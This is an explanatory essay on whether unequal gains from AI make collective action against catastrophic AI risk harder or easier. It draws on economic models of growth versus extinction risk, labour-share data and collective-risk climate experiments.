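# Economic Inequality and Collective Action on AI Risks

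## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make some people, companies and countries much richer and leave others poorer, while its gravest risks fall on everyone. The question is whether this inequality makes it harder for people to limit those risks together, which concerns economics and political science as much as AI policy. The gravest risks are called catastrophic AI risks, meaning risks of very large harm that people could hardly reverse, such as the loss of human control over AI systems. Limiting them would probably take coordinated governance, meaning rules that bind many companies or countries at once, such as common safety standards, limits on the pace of development, or treaties. These rules would apply above all to frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time.

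Inequality could make collective action on AI risks harder or easier. People who see others take most of the gains may trust them less and see little point in making sacrifices for a common purpose, and those who benefit from AI stand to lose from any limit on it. But if a few people receive the gains while everyone faces the danger, the majority has an unusually clear reason to demand limits, and such demands sometimes succeed.

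### Collective action and public goods

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each has a reason to let the others contribute instead. Suppose ten households live beside a river, and every €100 a household spends on the embankment lowers the expected flood damage to each of the ten houses by €30. If all ten spend €100, each avoids €300 in expected damage, a net gain of €200. A household that spends nothing while the other nine pay gains €270. However many neighbours pay, a household does better by keeping its money, because its own €100 lowers its own expected damage by only €30. If every household reasons this way, nobody pays and the embankment stays as it was.

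The embankment is a public good because it protects everyone on the street, whether or not they helped pay for it, and none of the ten houses can be excluded from that protection. Economists use the term "free-riding" for benefiting from such a good while leaving others to pay for it.

Inequality changes these incentives. If one house is so valuable that €100 of embankment saves its owner €120, that owner will pay without waiting for the neighbours. But if one household makes its living by digging gravel out of the bank, a sound embankment would end that income, so the household has a motive to tell the neighbours that the river is not dangerous.

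Safety from catastrophic AI risk is like the embankment, and often like the embankment with a gravel digger, because companies contribute to it largely through restraint, by testing for longer, releasing later, or deciding not to build a model. The company bears the cost of the delay, and the whole world shares the protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes how companies therefore invest less in safety than would be best for society, even when all of them recognise the common benefit. A company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep its standards unless somebody outside can enforce the promise.

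Ordinary product safety suffers less from collective action problems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper on the subject, says that market forces, regulation and liability give each company its own reasons to sell a safe product. Those reasons weaken for a catastrophe, whose victims are mostly not customers and whose damage no company could pay for. The paper leaves open whether a race between AI companies must become a collective action problem. Trust between companies makes such a problem less severe, while close competition among the leaders and a prize for the winner that far exceeds what the losers get make it worse. The last condition concerns distribution, because a more unequal prize gives companies more reason to cut corners.

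*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a company faces a collective action problem even if it expects to win such a prize and racing seems to suit it. On this argument, a company that won by haste would face the same catastrophic loss of control as everyone else, so joint restraint would leave even the winner better off. But a company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or the prize very large, can accept this reasoning and still prefer to race.

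Countries face the problem with no government above them to enforce cooperation. A country that restrains its AI companies gives up income and perhaps military power, while its rivals share the added safety without giving up anything. The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI face the same difficulty. Promises between countries must also last for years or decades, but governments change sooner than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a 2023 order in the United States that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended when the administration changed.

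A citizen has less at stake but faces the same incentive. Someone who gives up an evening to study the matter and write to a representative changes the odds by too little to notice, and would get the same protection if other people wrote instead.

In a primer summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum sort the possible solutions to collective action problems in AI into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community. They also point out that a race can bring beneficial AI sooner, so restraint can delay those benefits. Any of these solutions needs some agreement about who bears that loss, so the distribution of gains matters.

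### Three inequalities

"Inequality" has three meanings in this debate. The first is the current unequal distribution of income and wealth, which would exist without AI. The second is the unequal distribution of expected gains and losses from AI. The third is the unequal ability of people and organisations to influence public decisions.

Low income and expected losses from AI often go together, but not always. A programmer may earn more than a nurse and still have more to fear from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) therefore sorts workers by their role in production, not by skill, and groups coders with the workers AI can replace and nurses with those it cannot. A pensioner on a small income may gain from AI through a fund that holds technology shares. So a survey showing that poorer people dislike AI links that dislike to present income, but doesn't establish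 whether they dislike it because they are poor, because they expect to lose by it, or because they feel that nobody asked them.

Influence needs separate treatment because the other two can increase it. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, argue that if the gains from AI go to only a few people, high inequality will weaken democratic institutions through elite influence, corruption, populism and discontent, and that a weakened democracy will then be less able to reduce inequality through progressive policies. They warn that a shock such as large-scale job loss could speed up this cycle. This is an argument about what may happen, not a measurement. It includes both of the opposing tendencies described above, since elite influence could block limits on AI while discontent could create demand for them.

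### Four outcomes

Studies that bear on collective action measure at least four different outcomes:

- worry about AI;
- support for some regulation of it;
- support for slowing or banning advanced AI;
- action, such as signing a petition, giving money or casting a vote on the issue.

Worrying about AI, supporting some regulation, supporting a ban and taking action differ in how much a person has to give up. Worrying requires no sacrifice, and a respondent can favour some regulation without naming a rule that would burden anybody. A ban would mean giving something up, but supporting one in a questionnaire does not. Action takes time or money, and someone who chooses a candidate because of AI gives up the chance to choose one because of rents or schools.

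*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within two years at 20% on average. Workers who used the technology at work put the chance at 25%, and those who did not put it at 18%. Among users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers who used AI more therefore tended to worry more, which is not what one would expect if worry led directly to refusal. Fear of losing one's job is also different from fear of a catastrophe. Evidence on one of the four outcomes is not evidence on another, and a finding that some class of people worries more about AI does not show that its members would vote to restrain it.

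### How unequal the gains are so far

The broadest measure of the division between labour and capital is the labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In the United States it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay still rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year, but output per hour rose by 2.1%. As a share of all income in the economy, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6%, while domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2%, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal reported those figures in a story that the Hindustan Times ran as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

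These figures don't measure AI's effect. Lahart traces the long decline in labor's share to mostly older causes, including cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of a few very productive firms. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. Even the recent fall is disputed. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken excludes customs duties and similar taxes from total income, because neither workers nor owners receive them, and finds no decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. His data end two quarters before the record low, so the dispute remains unresolved. AI's effect is clearest in profits. Technology companies,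 which employ few people, now earn about 30% of all profits in the S&P 500 index of large firms, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, and Lahart attributes their outsize earnings largely to the building of AI infrastructure.

Two studies come closer to measuring AI's own effect on the labour share, and their results point in opposite directions. A working paper, summarised by its authors in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, uses records from over 95% of American employers between 2017 and 2024. Industries more exposed to generative AI gained output, jobs and wages, but workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output that the paper attributes to AI. Workers receive about 53 cents of the average dollar, so growth of this kind would lower the labour share even as it raised pay. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a study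 of listed companies in China, found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's AI intensity went with a labour share 2.3 points higher. Its measure of AI use is based on the text of annual reports, which may reflect what firms like to write about, and its comparison within firms misses the workers who lose out when business moves to a rival.

Controlled studies show that AI makes workers considerably more productive on particular tasks, and within one workplace the less skilled often gain most. These gains may not raise their pay. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a company can pass the gain on in wages or shorter hours, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in American job postings up to February 2025, or in layoffs up to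 November 2025, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their estimates rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8% for every ten percentage points of predicted AI adoption, but not smaller ones, and other studies they cite do find losses among young and entry-level workers. Access to the tools is also unequal. About 20% of workers who earn less than $50,000 use generative AI at work, compared with nearly half of those who earn more than $200,000.

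The contrast is sharper between countries. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched a million conversations per sample with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to occupations in more than 100 countries. Their index is zero when AI use follows employment evenly across the wage scale and approaches one when use is almost wholly in the best-paid jobs. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers, scored 0.98. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. Fan and Nguyen value the time AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined output of 86 countries, though other assumptions about market size give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The data cover one provider's consumer service and exclude China, and Fan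 and Nguyen do not determine whether workers or firms keep the gain.

Prakken sees no fall in the labour share yet but explains why one may come. As an illustration, if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and firms use about 11% more of it per worker, the ratio of their spending on AI to their spending on labour stays the same. If AI can replace workers almost perfectly, firms may instead use 20% more of it, and their spending on AI then grows by 8% relative to their spending on labour.

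Jackson and Kanik's model divides workers more finely. Below a certain level of AI productivity, nobody builds AI. Above it, wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, because they compete with its price. Wages rise faster than the economy for those who build AI, and at the same rate as the economy for everyone else. Total output grows, so taxes could in principle leave every group better off. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including a fixed supply of each kind of worker, and the model does not estimate when the changes would happen or how large they would be.

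Forecasters who work with markets tend to expect AI to benefit capital more than labour. Daco thinks the labour share could fall below 50% if gains stay concentrated in a few firms. Roytburg notes that in the 1990s cheaper software spread quickly through the economy and wage growth followed, but sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable. Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management told Lahart that he suspects more of AI's gains will go to investors than to workers, and that a political backlash will begin if the workers' share keeps falling sharply.

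### The links between inequality and collective action

Whether politics does push back, and against what, depends on several links, each of which can fail independently. The share of the gains that people expect may change how much risk they accept. Groups whose members differ in wealth and exposure may find it harder, or in some conditions easier, to pay for protection against a common danger. Views on what to do about AI may differ by income, education and occupation, and fear for jobs may either strengthen concern about catastrophe or displace it. Parties, companies and wealthy donors affect how far governments act on what people want. Compensating those who lose, or sharing gains between companies and countries, may secure agreements that would otherwise fail. Direct evidence on AI is recent and comes mostly from surveys. For several of these links, the better evidence comes from laboratory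 games, climate policy and trade, and it applies to AI only as far as the situations are alike.

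## How a person's share of the gains changes the risk they will accept

People who expect AI to make them richer have more reason to accept its dangers than people who face the same dangers but expect no gain. Economists have mostly studied the trade-off between gains and dangers for society as a whole, using one average person to represent everyone, but the same reasoning can show what happens when only some people gain.

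### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, using the numbers from his 2023 working paper, each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones chose 10%, about five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says he made up the 1%. Everyone consumes the same amount, the growth and the danger arrive at the same time, and death has a utility of zero, where utility measures how good a life is for the person living it.

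To put a value on life in the model, Jones starts from a common American estimate of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who may live another 40 years, or about $250,000 for each year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing that value, an expected loss of 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so society accepts the risk. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

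How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling adds the same amount however rich a person already is. If it is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never rise above a fixed ceiling. Jones's answers differ enormously between the two:

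- With a coefficient of 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, grow 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
- With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, whichever coefficient applies, because 2% of six is 12%, already more than the 10% gain.

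Jones then replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at adoption, and compares 10% growth with ordinary growth of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when the coefficient is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Even immediate infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% at a coefficient of 2, because utility cannot rise above the ceiling.

The higher coefficients have better support. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave. At those values, a planner acting for humanity would pay large sums to prevent extinction, and might give up advanced AI if the danger could not be removed. They warn, however, that these estimates come from how people spread their spending over time, which may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity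 should accept.

### One gamble with unequal shares

Jones's models have a single level of consumption, so they cannot show a conflict between people who gain and people who don't. A one-off version can. Take a person whose consumption is 1 and whose utility is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption and 6 is the value of a year of life from Jones's estimate. AI would either multiply that person's consumption by g or kill everyone. Refusing leaves the person with a utility of 6. Accepting gives 6 + ln(g) if all goes well and zero if it doesn't. The two choices are equally good when the chance of death is

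ln(g) / (6 + ln(g)),

and the person should refuse any greater risk.

In two hypothetical economies, AI doubles average consumption. In the first, everybody's consumption doubles, and everybody accepts a risk of up to about 10%. In the second, nine people in ten gain nothing and accept no risk, while the tenth consumes 11 times as much as before and accepts a risk of up to about 29%.

With a coefficient of 2, the matching utility function is 7 − 1/c, which also equals 6 when consumption is 1. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of death under both functions and also includes some people who start out poorer or richer than average.

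| Starting consumption and gain | Utility 6 + ln(c) | Utility 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Average, doubles | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Average, no change | 0% | 0% |
| Average, rises 11-fold | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Half the average, doubles | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| A tenth of the average, doubles | 15.8% | no meaningful answer |
| Ten times the average, doubles | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Ten times the average, rises 11-fold | 22.4% | 1.3% |

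The zero in the second row doesn't depend on the utility function, because somebody who gains nothing has no reason to accept any risk of death. The minority's tolerance, however, depends heavily on it. An average earner who becomes rich accepts a 29% risk of death under the first function and 13% under the second, while someone who was already rich accepts 22% under the first and barely 1% under the second. If AI's gains go mainly to people who are already rich, then under the second function they have very little reason to risk their lives for more.

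In this calculation, poor people who share in the gains will accept more risk than rich people. A person with a tenth of average consumption has less to lose and values each doubling as much as anybody, so the acceptable risk rises to about 16%. Jones also concludes from his own model that people in the poorest countries, and low-income Americans, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. The calculation does not work for very poor people under the utility function 7 − 1/c, which gives anyone with less than a seventh of average consumption a utility below zero, as if they would be better off dead.

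Sharing the gains equally would make the poor the strongest supporters of a risky technology. If AI paid everyone a sum equal to today's average consumption, instead of doubling everyone's income, the highest risk they would accept in the logarithmic version would be 39% for a person on a tenth of the average, 10% for the average person and 1% for a person on ten times the average.

### Whether sharing the gains buys speed

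This arithmetic suggests that concentrated gains give the majority more reason to limit AI and the minority more reason to press on. It also suggests that sharing the gains may increase support for faster development instead of restraint, which is an uncomfortable result for people who favour both equality and caution.

Whether sharing the gains equally makes people more cautious depends on how large the danger is. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and people have logarithmic utility, nine in ten would want to stop when the gains are concentrated, but everyone would want to go ahead when they are shared equally. If the chance is 15%, one in ten would still want to go ahead when the gains are concentrated, but nobody would when they are shared equally. Above 29%, nobody should want to proceed under either arrangement.

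Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the 10% line. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of about 10–25% in interviews. At those figures, people who shared the gains equally would mostly refuse to go ahead, while people who expected to gain 11-fold would agree. Forecasts on Metaculus imply a much lower chance of extinction through AI by 2100, about 3%, and at that level people who shared the gains equally would agree to go ahead. So two people who both want the gains shared can disagree about how sharing would affect safety because they disagree about the risk.

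A planner who adds up the utility of all ten people would also be more cautious in the unequal economy. The planner would accept a 10.4% risk when the doubling is shared and 3.8% when it goes to one person, or 7.7% and 1.5% if utility is 7 − 1/c. Unequal gains justify less risk because much of the money goes to someone who benefits little from it, so they do less good in total.

But there is no such planner, and the majority may not decide. Growiec and Prettner expect that the decision to deploy the most powerful AI will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest that they fear catastrophe unusually little and who may also feel that their rivals force them to gamble. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains a model in which competing firms in a large enough market race for human-level AI even though reaching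 it has a negative expected value for them. If a few people decide, the effect of concentrated gains on what those few want matters more than the effect on what the majority wants.

Some people would even lose income. In a model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves an ordinary household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. Buying publicly traded AI shares protects it only partly, because founders and early backers hold much of the valuable stock and do not sell it. Such a household may sensibly oppose AI that would make society richer on the whole, and government transfers could win it over. In the logarithmic version above, losing a quarter of one's consumption is about as bad as a 4.8% chance of death, so anyone expecting that loss would have a strong reason to resist even perfectly safe AI. The paper's results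 need some care, because an AI system generated all of it except the preface, where Chen notes that the result on blocking AI holds only if there is no extinction risk. The paper supports the claim that transfers can win consent to economic disruption, but not the claim that they can win consent to the risk of catastrophe.

### Waiting and paying for safety

In reality, people can accept a risk, refuse it, or spend time or money to reduce it. Houlden's (2024) *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to allow for a pause. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice.

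Delaying AI hurts people who would otherwise benefit from it sooner. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this loss for one leading AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% if development goes at full speed. Under a rule that puts safety research first and then repeats the same development path later, the chance falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research turns out to be more productive than the regulator had to assume, the smallest loss under such a rule is 4.1%. The parameters come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development,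 and Gan treats them as judgments rather than estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

In the worked example, an 8% risk would be acceptable to people who share in a doubling if utility is logarithmic, and very slightly too high if utility is 7 − 1/c. For the nine in ten who get nothing, it would be far too high in either case. They would also lose nothing from a longer delay, since they would never receive the delayed services, while the minority would lose a great deal. The two groups' interests therefore conflict more sharply over delay than over the risk itself.

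Willingness to pay for safety is distributed differently from the gains. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of its output, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers.

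These are averages, and in his model people with lower incomes put a lower money value on a year of their own lives. With logarithmic utility, a year of life for a person on a tenth of average consumption is worth 3.7 years of that person's own consumption, or about $15,000, compared with $240,000 for the average person. Poor people would pay far less to reduce the same danger because they have less money and each dollar they give up is a bigger loss to them, not because their lives matter less. A common fund for safety would therefore rely on contributions from the rich, who may also have the largest stake in developing AI quickly.

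### Longer lives instead of higher incomes

AI might also bring cures, which would raise the risk people will accept more than any plausible gain in income would. In Jones's single-gamble model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when the coefficient of risk aversion is 2. Extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Jones says these extra years are in the same units as the risk, since both concern life and death.

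In the one-off version, a small medical gain is enough to make people accept a substantial risk. A person with 40 years to live who values future years as much as present ones would accept up to a 10.4% chance of death in exchange for 4.6 more years, which are worth as much to them as doubling their consumption for life. Suppose the money still goes to one person in ten, but new treatments give everybody five more years. The highest risk that the other nine would accept rises from zero to about 11%. Access to a risky technology's medical benefits may therefore do more to reconcile people to it than a share in its profits.

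*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) takes this argument furthest. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die of old age without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, a launch lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the average life would still be longer at any risk below one third.

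Bostrom also models safety research that lowers the danger over time, discounts distant years, and allows for people who value the first extra century more than the tenth. The best delay is then often a few months or years, so the figures above do not justify launching at once. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving fast until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

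Bostrom also argues that the best launch date differs between people. Other things equal, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, and so should the poor and the miserable because they have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society is earlier too. He doesn't think the younger populations of poor countries give them a reason to prefer delay, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

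The argument that poverty gives people a reason to hurry assumes that the poor will get the treatments and the abundance. Bostrom explicitly leaves out who would receive the profits and which countries would benefit most. That's a reasonable limit for his purpose, but the question of who benefits matters a great deal here. A poor person should prefer an early launch if they will share in the gains and no launch if they won't. The argument therefore depends on how the benefits will be shared, which no one has settled.

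### Do people reason this way?

The calculations describe what would serve a person's own interests if the risk and the gain were known. Real people know neither, and Bostrom lists several reasons why their stated preferences may differ from what would benefit them. People hold different beliefs about the danger and about life after the launch. A grandparent may want a slower launch for a grandchild's sake, and some people may want a faster one for profit or glory. Others may misjudge their own interests.

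The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's reasoning a man of that age should be more willing than a younger one to gamble on a longer life. Instead, he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

People also care about how others fare. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), a study of choices between gambles, found that most participants were more sensitive to inequality in society than to risk to themselves. The study was not about AI, and it included few gambles about inequality. But if its finding applies to AI, the minority who would gain 11-fold while their neighbours got nothing might accept less risk than the formula allows them,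 because that outcome would trouble them. The majority's limit would not change, because it is already zero.

The formula also treats human extinction as no worse for a person than their own death. Under Jones's assumptions, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person faces a one-in-ten chance of dying. He accepts that many people feel the first is worse, and that this would lower the maximum risk they would accept. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may have evolved to fear shared dangers more than private ones of the same size, because a family line can survive the death of one member but not the death of everybody.

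Surveys that break down results by income test this only indirectly, because a person's current income may not reflect the gains they expect from AI. If people who were promised a share, and believed the promise, became less supportive of restraint, that would be better evidence.

### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, but most of these calculations leave them out. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and he writes in the paper's preface that an all-things-considered answer would have to account for other factors.

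Counting future people usually lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose someone whose consumption would double values the existence of all future generations together as much as their own life. Under logarithmic utility, the highest risk they would accept falls from 10.4% to 5.5%. For someone whose consumption would grow 11-fold, it falls from 29% to 17%. Winners and losers still disagree, but over a smaller range of risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even larger ones.

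Longer lives can reverse the effect of giving more weight to the future. In Jones's case of infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. That result depends on a society valuing a great many long lives so highly that it will risk having none. The unborn would bear most of that risk, but they have no say in the decision and cannot be promised a share of the gains in return for their consent.

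## Whether unequal groups can cooperate against a shared danger

People who decide that a danger is too great can often reduce it only by acting together. One well-known argument suggests that inequality helps. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group is more likely to get a public good when one member has a very large stake in it, because that member may gain enough to pay for the good alone, like the owner of the valuable house by the river.

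Olson also saw drawbacks. The large member buys only as much of the good as is worthwhile for itself. If the first €100 of embankment saves the owner €120 and the next €100 would save the owner €80, the owner stops after the first, even if the second would save the neighbours €300 between them. The large member also bears most of the cost while the small ones pay little or nothing, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

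In the 1980s, later theorists including Peter Warr and Theodore Bergstrom and colleagues showed that small redistributions of wealth can leave the total supply of a public good unchanged (cited in Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori, 2023, *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*). Suppose two households both pay for the embankment and care only about its height and their own spending money. If €50 moves from one to the other, the household that lost it can pay €50 less towards the embankment, and the household that gained it can pay €50 more. Both then have the same embankment and the same spending money as before. The result no longer holds when the transfer is so large that one household stops paying.

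These arguments assume that people care only about what they end up with and that they easily settle on an outcome. But members with different means may disagree about what each owes. With many ways to split the cost, they may not agree on one in time, and the richest members may buy protection for themselves and stop paying for everyone else's. Experimenters have tested how much these problems matter, mostly with games about climate change.

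### The collective-risk game

The standard game comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and never gets that money back. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, there is a 90% chance that they lose that remaining money.

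An equal share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round. If everyone pays this, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average, a fifth of what each player keeps by cooperating.

Each player's best choice depends on what the others pay. If the other five have paid €100 in total, the sixth should pay the missing €20, because keeping €20 for certain is better than an expected €4 from paying nothing. If the other five will pay only €60, the sixth can't bring the total to €120 even by giving everything, and should pay nothing. Everyone paying €20 and nobody paying are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Unlike the householders by the river, these players have a selfish reason to contribute, provided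 they trust the others to do the same.

Milinski and colleagues tested groups facing a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of loss, and most groups failed to reach the target. Failure is understandable at the lower chances. With a 50% chance of loss, a player who pays nothing keeps €20 on average, the same as one who pays a fair share, and with a 10% chance a player who pays nothing keeps €36. But about half the groups failed even at 90%, when cooperation was clearly worthwhile. Inequality can't explain those failures, because every player had the same money.

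### Rich and poor players in the same group

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality to the game. They recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg and set the chance of loss at 50%. For the first three rounds, a computer made the payments, taking €2 a round from everyone in equal groups, and €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three in unequal groups. By the time players could choose for themselves, the common account held €36 in every group, but each unequal group had three rich players with €40 and three poor players with €28. The design imitates climate change, where the rich countries are roughly those that have already used most of the atmosphere's capacity for emissions.

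If everyone paid €2 a round from then on, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player would finish with €14, the same as the expected amount if nobody paid. The poor therefore gained from cooperation only if the rich paid more than the poor did. The rich had no selfish reason to pay more than €20 each over the seven remaining rounds, so an agreement could leave both groups better off only if the rich paid between €14 and €20 each and the poor paid the rest.

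In some groups, Tavoni and colleagues let players make two non-binding pledges of how much they would pay. The table shows how many of the ten groups in each of the four versions of the experiment reached the target.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are small. If inequality made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between five and two, in the same direction, about one time in six. The experiment on its own is only suggestive, and how the groups succeeded and failed is more informative than the totals.

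In successful unequal groups, rich and poor players had paid about the same amount by the end, around €20 each, so the rich had made up for their easier start. In unequal groups that failed, the poor had paid €18.17 on average and the rich €12.83. The difference appeared in the first round in which players could choose their payments, when the rich paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. That is plausible, but they did not assign players to be generous or mean, so the successful groups may have contained more cooperative people.

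After the game, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more, so people's views of fairness tended to suit their own position. Among the rich, 75% of those in successful groups agreed, and 53% of those in groups that failed.

Pledges helped even though nobody could enforce them. Unequal groups pledged an average of €32.6 per group for the last three rounds and paid an average of €31.8. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that in another collective-risk experiment, messages about players' feelings and expectations improved outcomes even in culturally mixed groups. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when their group fell behind, but committed free riders ignored them.

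### When everyone pays, but not equally

A group can succeed and still share the cost very unevenly. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the game at a public fair in Barcelona, where 324 visitors aged 11 to 73 played in groups of six with a 90% chance of loss. Players in unequal groups started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. All groups, equal and unequal, reached the €120 target.

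The richest players gave the most money but the smallest share of what they had. Those with €60 gave 46.6% of it, about €28, while those with €20 gave 71.4%, about €14. The richest started with three times as much as the poorest and finished with five to six times as much. Part of this gap came from the rules, which capped payments at €4 a round and so limited the richest to giving two-thirds of their money, though they gave well below that limit.

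The poorest had good reason to pay. With a 90% chance of loss, €20 was worth only €2 on average if the group failed, so a player who gave €14 and kept €6 still did better if the group succeeded. In Magdeburg, where the chance of loss was 50%, the poor gained nothing by paying the same as the rich. A severe enough danger may therefore bring poor people into a common effort even on bad terms. This is the opposite of Olson's exploitation of the great by the small. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), another study of the collective-risk game, also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor.

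It isn't clear why every group in Barcelona succeeded when half of Milinski's had failed. The researchers spent the €120 on planting trees if a group reached its target, but Milinski and colleagues had also promised to spend successful groups' money on a climate cause. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2017) rule out a better-informed public as the explanation, because 91% of participants failed basic questions about climate change. They also report that two-thirds of players agreed that people with more money should contribute more, but in the unequal groups, those who agreed most strongly contributed less than the others.

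### What counts as a fair share

Paying €20 each is the obvious rule when players start with equal money, but several rules look fair when they don't. Vicens and colleagues name three: everyone pays the same amount, everyone pays the same proportion of their money, or everyone finishes with the same money. Under these rules, a player with €20 would pay €20, €10 or nothing, respectively, and a player with €60 would pay €20, €30 or €40.

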